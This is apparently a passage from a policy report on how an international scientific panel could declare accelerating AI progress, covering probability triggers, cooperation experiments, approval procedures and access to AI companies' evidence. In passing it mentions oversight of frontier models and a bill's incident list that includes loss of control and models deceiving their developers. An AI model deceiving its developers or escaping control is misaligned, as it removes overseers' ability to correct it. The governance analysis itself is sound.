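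Jeffrey was right about the final step, but judgements also enter earlier. METR's estimate of 1.9 came from one set of assumptions about the difficulty of test questions, and other sets that fitted about as well gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Somebody had to choose which set to use in the main analysis, and an analyst who worried more about missing an acceleration than about raising a false alarm might have chosen differently, without ever "accepting" a hypothesis.

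Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) proposes hedging a finding until nobody could reasonably doubt it. Instead of choosing between 1.1 and 2.9, the panel could report that the estimate lies between them, depending on an assumption the data do not settle. But that range runs from a barely noticeable speed-up to an emergency. The 2026 safety report's four "plausible" scenarios are also beyond reasonable doubt, and they give a minister very little help in deciding what to do.

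Betz's method therefore works best as a supplement to a probability. A panel can publish the hedged range, which anyone should accept, and then its members' probability, labelled as their judgement. The probability still involves value judgements, but much smaller ones than a category does, because the panel does not have to decide how much certainty governments need.

### When a probability is high enough to act

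Suppose acting costs a government C and would prevent a loss of L. If the government acts, it pays C whatever happens. If it waits, it loses L with probability p, so its expected loss is p × L. It does better to act when p × L is greater than C, which means when p is greater than C/L, its action threshold.

With C = 1 and L = 10, the threshold is 10%. If a panel calls acceleration "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, the probability can be anywhere from 0 to 33%, so the government can't tell whether to act. At 5% the expected loss from waiting is 0.5 and waiting is better, but at 25% the expected loss is 2.5 and the government should act. "Unlikely" is correct in both cases, and in practice it is probably worse than uninformative, since the experiments described earlier found that it directs readers' attention to reasons why something will not happen.

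C and L are hard to estimate. If inspections would prevent only half of the loss, the threshold doubles to 20%. Governments that agree about the probability may also disagree about L. METR's forecasters differed enormously over what acceleration would lead to. A government that sets L at 100 should act at 1%, while one that sets it at 2 should wait for 50%. A declaration has to give a probability rather than a category to suit both governments.

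A panel that declares a category implies a view of these costs, even if it never states one. A false alarm wastes C, and a missed acceleration costs L minus the C that the government saved by waiting. A panel that waits until it is 95% sure treats a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss. Scientists often use that standard for research findings, but it would be a strange one for a warning.

### What a shared trigger can do

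However, governments may need to act together, and they cannot tell when to do so from a probability alone. Two countries might each accept inspections of their laboratories only if the other did. Suppose one wants to start when the probability reaches 60%, and the other at 80%. At 70%, the first is ready but the second is not, so neither acts. If they have agreed in advance to start at 70%, the first starts later than it wanted and the second earlier, but each gets the other's cooperation.

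The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran experiments that show why a clear line can matter. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), players in groups of ten could each contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool. Each player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each, and every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each player. If the pool fell short of a threshold, a "catastrophe" cost every player €15. Players could announce a group target and make pledges beforehand, but neither was binding.

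When everyone knew the threshold was 150 chips, most groups reached it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did little to reduce cooperation. But when the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200, cooperation collapsed.

The payoffs explain the difference. If the threshold is 150 and a player expects the others to bring the pool to 149, adding one more chip saves that player €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra chip in that range costs €1 and cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the player who buys the chip, who also gets the usual €0.05. The ten players together gain €2 from the chip, so they would all be better off if everyone contributed, but each player has a financial reason not to.

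Slightly better knowledge does not help much. In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found that groups often succeeded below a certain width but were almost certain to fail above it. With the payoffs above, an expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. Narrowing it from 100–200 to 130–170 would not remove the incentive to free-ride.

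Firm thresholds produced cooperation in the experiments, but those thresholds marked the point at which disaster struck. A panel's trigger is only a convention, so the results do not show that a panel should announce a category. If a panel declared "AI acceleration" at 70%, countries would still not know how much restraint would prevent a disaster, and that kind of uncertainty ruined cooperation in the game. A country that doubted the danger started at the trigger would have the same reason as before to leave the restraint to others. The trigger helps only if an agreement ties each country's obligations to it and penalizes countries that ignore them.

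AI also has fewer players than the game, since a handful of companies in two or three countries build the leading models. If only two players shared the same total gains and losses, each would get back €1 rather than €0.20 for an expensive chip, and so break even. Cooperation might therefore survive more uncertainty than it did among the ten students. But a company that keeps developing AI while its rivals pause can win their customers, a temptation the game did not include.

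### A probability with a preset trigger

A panel can publish a probability of acceleration and still give governments a shared trigger, if it automatically issues a categorical finding when the probability reaches a level those governments chose beforehand. This would follow Jeffrey's division of labour, since the panel would estimate the probability and leave governments to decide how high it must be.

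A panel declaring AI acceleration would first need a published definition that names the index, the baseline period, the minimum speed-up and how long it must last, and whether unreleased models count. It would also need a rule for revisions to the index. METR's new tasks shortened its estimated doubling time by 18%, and a panel that switched from the old series to the new one halfway through would have mistaken the change in tasks for an acceleration. Running both series in parallel for a year would prevent this.

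The panel would then update two probabilities every quarter, one for the speed-up and one for AI as its main cause. Suppose the trigger is 70%, and six successive updates for the speed-up are 62, 71, 68, 73, 74 and 69%. A simple rule would switch the category on at the second update, off at the third, on at the fourth and off again at the sixth, although the panel's view hardly changed. If the rule instead required two updates in a row above 70% to switch the category on and two below 50% to switch it off, the category would switch on at the fifth update and stay on. This rule delays the declaration by one quarter, during which a real acceleration would continue without anyone having to respond.

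Several triggers would be better than one, because some actions are more burdensome than others. Governments could require laboratories to report their internal test scores at a probability of 20%, send inspectors at 50% and consider limits on training at 80%. The less burdensome measures would then start early, and the information they produced would improve later estimates.

A simpler alternative is to base the trigger on a measurement instead of a panel's judgment. Pachocki proposed something close to this, in which laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor their models had reached a set milestone. A measured trigger is quick to apply and hard to dispute, but laboratories may find ways around it. Lorica reports Anthropic's objection that a limit on pretraining would encourage laboratories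 to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Members of a panel can notice such a shift and allow for it.

They can also shade their figures. If 70% triggers inspections, a member who dislikes inspections has a reason to say 69%. Any threshold may have a similar effect. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Brinsa recounts that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was defensible, but it placed Anthropic clearly below a threshold that its central estimate nearly reached.

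Publishing every member's estimate, without names, would make this harder to hide. If nine of 40 members said exactly 69% and none said 70 or 71%, readers would suspect that some had chosen their number to stay below 70%. Using the median also limits one member's influence, since lowering an estimate from 69% to 5% doesn't change the median if 69% was already below it.

An AI panel should publish a probability even when laboratories withhold data, and say how much the missing data might change it. Otherwise the panel could reward obstruction, as the famine rules can. If its members believe a company is withholding scores because they are high, the panel should raise the probability.

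### False alarms and late calls

A sensible rule for when to act will often produce false alarms. Suppose the panel gives a 20% probability on ten separate occasions, with C = 1 and L = 10. Acting every time costs 10 and, if the panel is well calibrated, prevents two losses worth 20. The government comes out 10 ahead even though eight of the ten alarms were false. The government should explain this before the first alarm, because the explanation will sound like an excuse afterwards. Repeated false alarms may also make governments and companies slower to respond, which the calculation leaves out.

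Late declarations are harder to avoid because a change of pace takes time to show. Suppose an index normally rises one point a month and individual models land about three points above or below the trend. If the pace doubles, the newest model will be three points above the old trend after three months, which could be chance. After six months it will be six points above, and most panels would start to believe that the pace had changed. By then, AI will have made a year's progress at the old pace in half a year. Access to unreleased models would shorten the delay, as it did for METR.

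A published probability reduces the problem because it can start rising before the evidence is conclusive. The panel might raise its estimate from 15% to 30% after three months, which would be enough for any government with a 20% threshold to act.

The panel's forecasts are hard to score when the event is rare. Suppose three panels each make forecasts for the same 20 quarters, and one dangerous acceleration begins in that time. The first panel always says 0%, and the second always says 5%. The third says 40% in four quarters, including the one when the acceleration begins, and 2% in the other 16.

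| Panel | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Cost to a government with C = 1 and L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.050 | 10 |
| Always 5% | 0.048 | 10 |
| 2% or 40% | 0.042 | 4 |

The Brier scores are close together because all three panels did well in the many quarters when nothing happened. The panel that always said 0% was right 95% of the time but was useless. The panels differ much more in what following them would have cost. A government with a threshold of 10% would never have acted if it followed either of the first two, and would have lost 10. Following the third, it would have acted in four quarters, at a cost of 4, and avoided the loss. Reviewers should therefore assess both how accurate a panel's figures were and what governments would have saved or lost by following them at several thresholds.

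One event in 20 quarters is still very little evidence, and the third panel may just have been lucky. The panel should also forecast dozens of smaller questions related to acceleration, such as OpenAI's loss at the end of the year or the result of the trial with year-old models. Bad calibration on these would be a clear warning about its main estimate, though good calibration would not prove that estimate sound, since nobody has a record of forecasting the automation of research.

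Numerical forecasts at least let readers see how far off a forecast was and ask what the forecaster missed. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR then estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast, mostly because of AI.

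## Who should approve a declaration of AI acceleration

Once a panel has agreed on a probability, it still needs rules about who may change the number or the sentence containing it. The bodies described so far use five arrangements, and a panel on AI acceleration could copy any of them.

| Arrangement | Who can block a sentence | Speed | Access to evidence | How dissent appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
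| Governments approve line by line (IPCC) | In practice, any determined government | Years, including about six months of reviews | Mostly published research | Softer wording, a deletion or, rarely, a footnote |
| Independent writers with government-nominated advisers (*International AI Safety Report*) | The writers and their chair | Six months to a year | Published sources | Usually as "experts disagree" |
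| Standing panel of scientists (UN panel) | A large enough group of members | Months | Mostly published sources | Not shown, under a "broad consensus" |
| Agency heads with printed dissents (US intelligence) | The agency heads together | Weeks to months | Secret intelligence | In the text, under the agency's name |
| Technical classification and a separate review committee (famine) | The committee | Two to three weeks for the review | Raw data, where analysts can collect it | Analysts who cannot agree pass the case to the committee |

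After approving a text line by line, governments find it awkward to dispute evidence they accepted in front of each other. Officials also learn the subject by negotiating. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, value this learning because the same officials take part in other talks on AI. But delegates can also weaken or delete a finding, as they did in Madrid and Berlin.

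Independent writers can write the forecasts and scenarios, which governments would be most tempted to fight over. Advisers nominated by governments can object but cannot stop publication. In 2024, Ireland's nominee to the safety report's advisory panel recorded a concern that the report's tone was "excessively negative", but had no power to remove anything from it.

A standing panel keeps its members between reports, so it can revise a probability every quarter and build the record of forecasts that readers need to judge its calibration. This is hard for writers who meet once a year.

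Printing dissents shows readers who disagrees and removes much of the pressure for vague wording. AI has no close equivalent of the American intelligence agencies, but several countries have government institutes that test AI models. The heads of these institutes could sign a joint finding, and an institute that put the probability of acceleration at 40% when the others said 75% could print its own figure.

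In the famine system, one group analyses the data and another checks the result, and no government votes on the analysis or the check. The process is quick because the thresholds for famine already exist. A committee could not check a finding on AI acceleration this way until somebody had defined "AI acceleration" just as precisely.

### Two proposals that disagree

After a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single body could be both fast and politically accepted, so they proposed two. The UN would run a broad assessment lasting several years, which scientists and governments would write together, much as they do at the IPCC. A separate group of academics would report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI, and policymakers would do little more than endorse the list of questions. They warned that a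 purely scientific panel inside the UN might dilute the discussion of risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

A year later the UN created roughly the kind of panel they had warned against. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) call this a good choice in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a United Nations University brief. Velasco heads AI policy at a UN office, so she is not a detached judge. They argue that experts are more credible when they assess evidence and leave rule-making to others. Their oldest example is UNSCEAR, the UN's committee on atomic radiation, which has worked this way since 1955. Governments supply data and comment on drafts but don't approve the reports, which the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to shape safety standards.

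Pouget and colleagues also considered UNSCEAR, but doubted that its model would suit AI. Radiation science is fairly stable, and the committee avoids the economic benefits of nuclear technology and has only 31 member countries. A finding on AI acceleration would be about as narrow as a finding on radiation doses, but the evidence changes every month and some of the world's largest companies have a financial stake in the answer.

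Neither paper measures what government approval adds. Both compare well-known bodies, and the successful ones may have had easier subjects. Velasco and colleagues also describe a failure, an international assessment of agriculture by more than 400 experts that ended in 2008. It criticised industrial farming, and the United States, Canada and Australia rejected it. Governments had taken part and met in a plenary to approve it, so involving them does not guarantee that they will accept the result.

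### Evidence inside the companies

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which contains the safety report's founding rules, describes the report's editions as syntheses of scientific literature. Pouget and colleagues point out that the first edition had no way to use secret or proprietary data. That limit is tolerable in a survey of risks but serious for a finding on acceleration, since METR's best evidence about Anthropic came from models the company had not released.

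The companies also have a stake in the finding, which could bias them in either direction. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer. A panel that agreed would advertise the products of his company, Anthropic, and perhaps also bring limits on its research closer. In October, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that a leaked bill the company had been circulating was much weaker than one already before Congress. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next one, and proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading proves little, but a panel would not know the direction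 of the companies' bias, so it could not correct for it by adding or subtracting a few points.

Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries collect data from several companies, strip out the trade secrets and pass on the rest. METR has done something like this for Anthropic, but the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A better agreement would fix the questions in advance and require the company to answer them, while letting it withhold details such as a model's name and training method. The intermediary could then still report, for example, how much faster the company's internal test scores had risen than in the year before.

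Existing laws would give a public body very little of this. The frontier AI laws of California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents, and California's also protects whistleblowers, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the news site The Paypers. Illinois has a similar law that will also require annual independent audits, but only from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state bills tended to pass when they mirrored what the industry was already doing, which may be why the laws require so little that is new.

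The European Union's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself, with access to source code if necessary. But the Act covers models on the European market, so unreleased models may fall outside it.

Much of the US government's access rests on agreements with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with a White House task force to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that the agreement is not binding. The "key areas" that the new controls must monitor are not yet fully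 defined, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (IT之家, 2026), so they may or may not include the pace of research.

The companies will also choose their own auditors. In a coalition letter to the Senate in September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had complained that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" and asked for mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026).

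Congress has three main bills before it, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare.

| Bill | Who would see inside the companies | What they would learn about the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators placed in the companies | Test results from before internal use as well as public release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Test results for models that need approval before release |
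| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Whatever their assessments happen to cover |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required about five companies to retain a verification organisation for continuous assessment, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Its list of critical safety incidents covers stolen or altered model weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control, and models that deceive their developers (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). AI research could double in speed without any of these happening. The bill's sponsor has since revised it.

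The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a panel would need. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to stay within them. Officials could hardly enforce those limits without measuring the growth. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time. The bill is also at an early stage, and its sponsors are still seeking advice on the text, according to their statement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

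All three bills concern what American officials and auditors may see. An international panel would get the evidence only if Congress or an agreement between governments provided for it. The panel would also need similar evidence from China, or its finding would effectively be about American companies.

### Rival governments and slow talks

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to the UN panel's *Preliminary Report*. Companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading models, and most other governments lack the expertise to assess them. If governments had to approve a finding on acceleration line by line, most delegates would vote on evidence they could not check, and the United States and China, which have the most at stake, could each delay the text.

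It isn't obvious whether either country would support or oppose a finding of acceleration. China might welcome one that led to limits on American laboratories. But *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that such limits would slow China as well, because Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and could steal American methods. A Chinese delegate who believed this might oppose the finding.

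Unanimous agreement is also harder to reach in a larger group. If each delegation independently has a 1% chance of objecting to a given sentence, the chance of at least one objection among 195 delegations is 86%. Among 40 scientists with the same individual chance, it is 33%, and under the UN panel's rule a single objection would not block the sentence.

A smaller host would be quicker but would leave someone out. Pouget and colleagues rated three candidates for their annual report:

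- The OECD has the strongest record of producing technical reports every year, but China could probably not join as an equal partner.
- The network of national AI safety institutes has the technical staff, but represents a small group of mostly rich and friendly countries.
- The International Science Council, a non-governmental body, is the most independent and inclusive of the three, but often has to raise money project by project.

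If a declaration is meant to trigger action in both Washington and Beijing, leaving China out of the body that approves it would be a worse fault than uncertain funding. The UN panel, which didn't exist when they wrote, has both American and Chinese members.

The time a review takes also matters, more for some claims than for others. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by 13% during a three-week review like the famine committee's, and to 2.8 times its starting value during six months of government and expert comments. "Progress sped up in early 2026" would still be true in the autumn, so the only loss would be any action governments might have taken in the meantime. But "Progress is now twice as fast as in 2025" could be wrong by the time delegates approved it.

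### Scientists settle the finding, governments set the rules

A design could combine elements of both papers. Governments would negotiate everything except the finding itself, and would do so before the finding is made.

| Decision | Who makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as AI acceleration | Governments, from a draft by scientists | In advance, with a yearly review |
| Which data companies must supply | Governments | In advance |
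| The trigger probability and what follows from it | Governments | In advance |
| The current probability | The scientific panel | Every quarter |
| Whether the panel kept to the definition | A separate review committee | Within three weeks of a trigger |

Parts of this arrangement have been proposed or used elsewhere. Pouget and colleagues propose that policymakers endorse only the scope of the annual report. Member states of IPBES, the intergovernmental platform on biodiversity, agree on the objectives and outline of each assessment at the start, though they also approve the summary at the end. The fixed thresholds and the second committee come from the famine system.

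The main advantage of setting the rules in advance is that governments would argue about them before knowing whom the finding would hurt. In Berlin, delegates could see which countries the deleted figures embarrassed. A delegate choosing in 2027 between a trigger of 60% and one of 70% cannot be sure whether the choice will help or harm their country's laboratories in 2029.

Governments could still make a fair guess at whether a proposed definition would be met, because so much of the data is already public. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast. If governments define acceleration as a pace 1.5 times the old one, Anthropic's record already appears to qualify, but if they define it as a doubling, the record falls just short. Negotiators would certainly run this calculation. A government that wanted no declaration could also ask to exclude unreleased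 models, which would sound like a technical request but would remove the most informative evidence. Governments could then repeat the Berlin deletions while setting definitions, when fewer people would notice.

As a safeguard, the scientists could publish their draft definition before talks begin, with a list of the past periods that would have met it. Anyone could then see how each amendment would change the list. If an amendment cut the list from three periods to none, the government that proposed it would have to explain why.

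A definition can also go out of date. Governments might agree on one that relies on pretraining loss, and companies might then make their next gains through reinforcement learning. The panel should therefore be free to state, outside the formal trigger, that progress has accelerated in a way the definition misses. Such a statement would have no automatic consequences, but governments would know that their rules needed revising. Without this freedom, scientists might have to report that acceleration had not occurred when most of them believed it had.

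The advance negotiation would also be slow. Governments agreed to set up the UN panel in September 2024 but did not settle its terms until August 2025, in a process that the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls arduous. Those terms covered membership and mandate. Trigger levels and inspections would be much more contentious, so agreeing on them would probably take more than a year. But governments would do this once, with shorter reviews afterwards, whereas line-by-line approval would require a negotiation for every finding. During the first negotiation, the panel could publish its quarterly probabilities, and any government could act on them.

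The split would also give governments more reason to care who is appointed, since they could no longer edit the finding. The UN panel's members serve three-year terms, and a scientist who wants a second term may hesitate to annoy the governments that vote on reappointment. Longer terms with no reappointment would reduce this pressure. Publishing the members' estimates without names would also help, since governments could not punish anyone for a particular estimate.

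### Findings that governments did not approve

One objection to approval by experts alone is that governments will ignore a finding they had no part in. A minister who disliked a declaration of AI acceleration could dismiss it as the opinion of 40 academics, and might face little criticism at home.

Approval offers only limited protection against this. The United States approved the IPCC's 2018 summary while denying that it endorsed the findings, and three governments rejected the agricultural assessment despite its plenary. Regulators have used UNSCEAR's unapproved reports for decades. The UN General Assembly acknowledges those reports in its resolutions, which gives them some official standing without letting anyone rewrite them. It could do the same for a declaration on AI.

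Under the split design, governments would also have approved the part that binds them. A state that has signed an agreement to admit inspectors once the panel's probability passes 70% has accepted that obligation, even if it disagrees with the panel's latest figure. To escape it, the state would have to break the agreement, leave it or show that the panel had misapplied the definition. The review committee would hear that last complaint and could answer it within weeks.

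This reply is weaker when acting would require a government to give up a lot. Sudan's government took part in the famine classification system but suspended its participation the day before an unwelcome report. A country that believed it was about to win a race to more powerful AI would have a far stronger motive to withdraw, and no approval procedure is likely to stop it. The IPCC's method has an advantage here because governments that object can stay in the process and negotiate the wording, though the result is often a sentence that commits nobody to anything.

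Governments could reduce the temptation by starting with light requirements. If the first trigger only required companies to report their internal test scores to the panel, few countries would gain much by leaving over it. The panel would get better evidence, and governments could see how it handled one or two declarations before letting its figures trigger inspections or limits on training.
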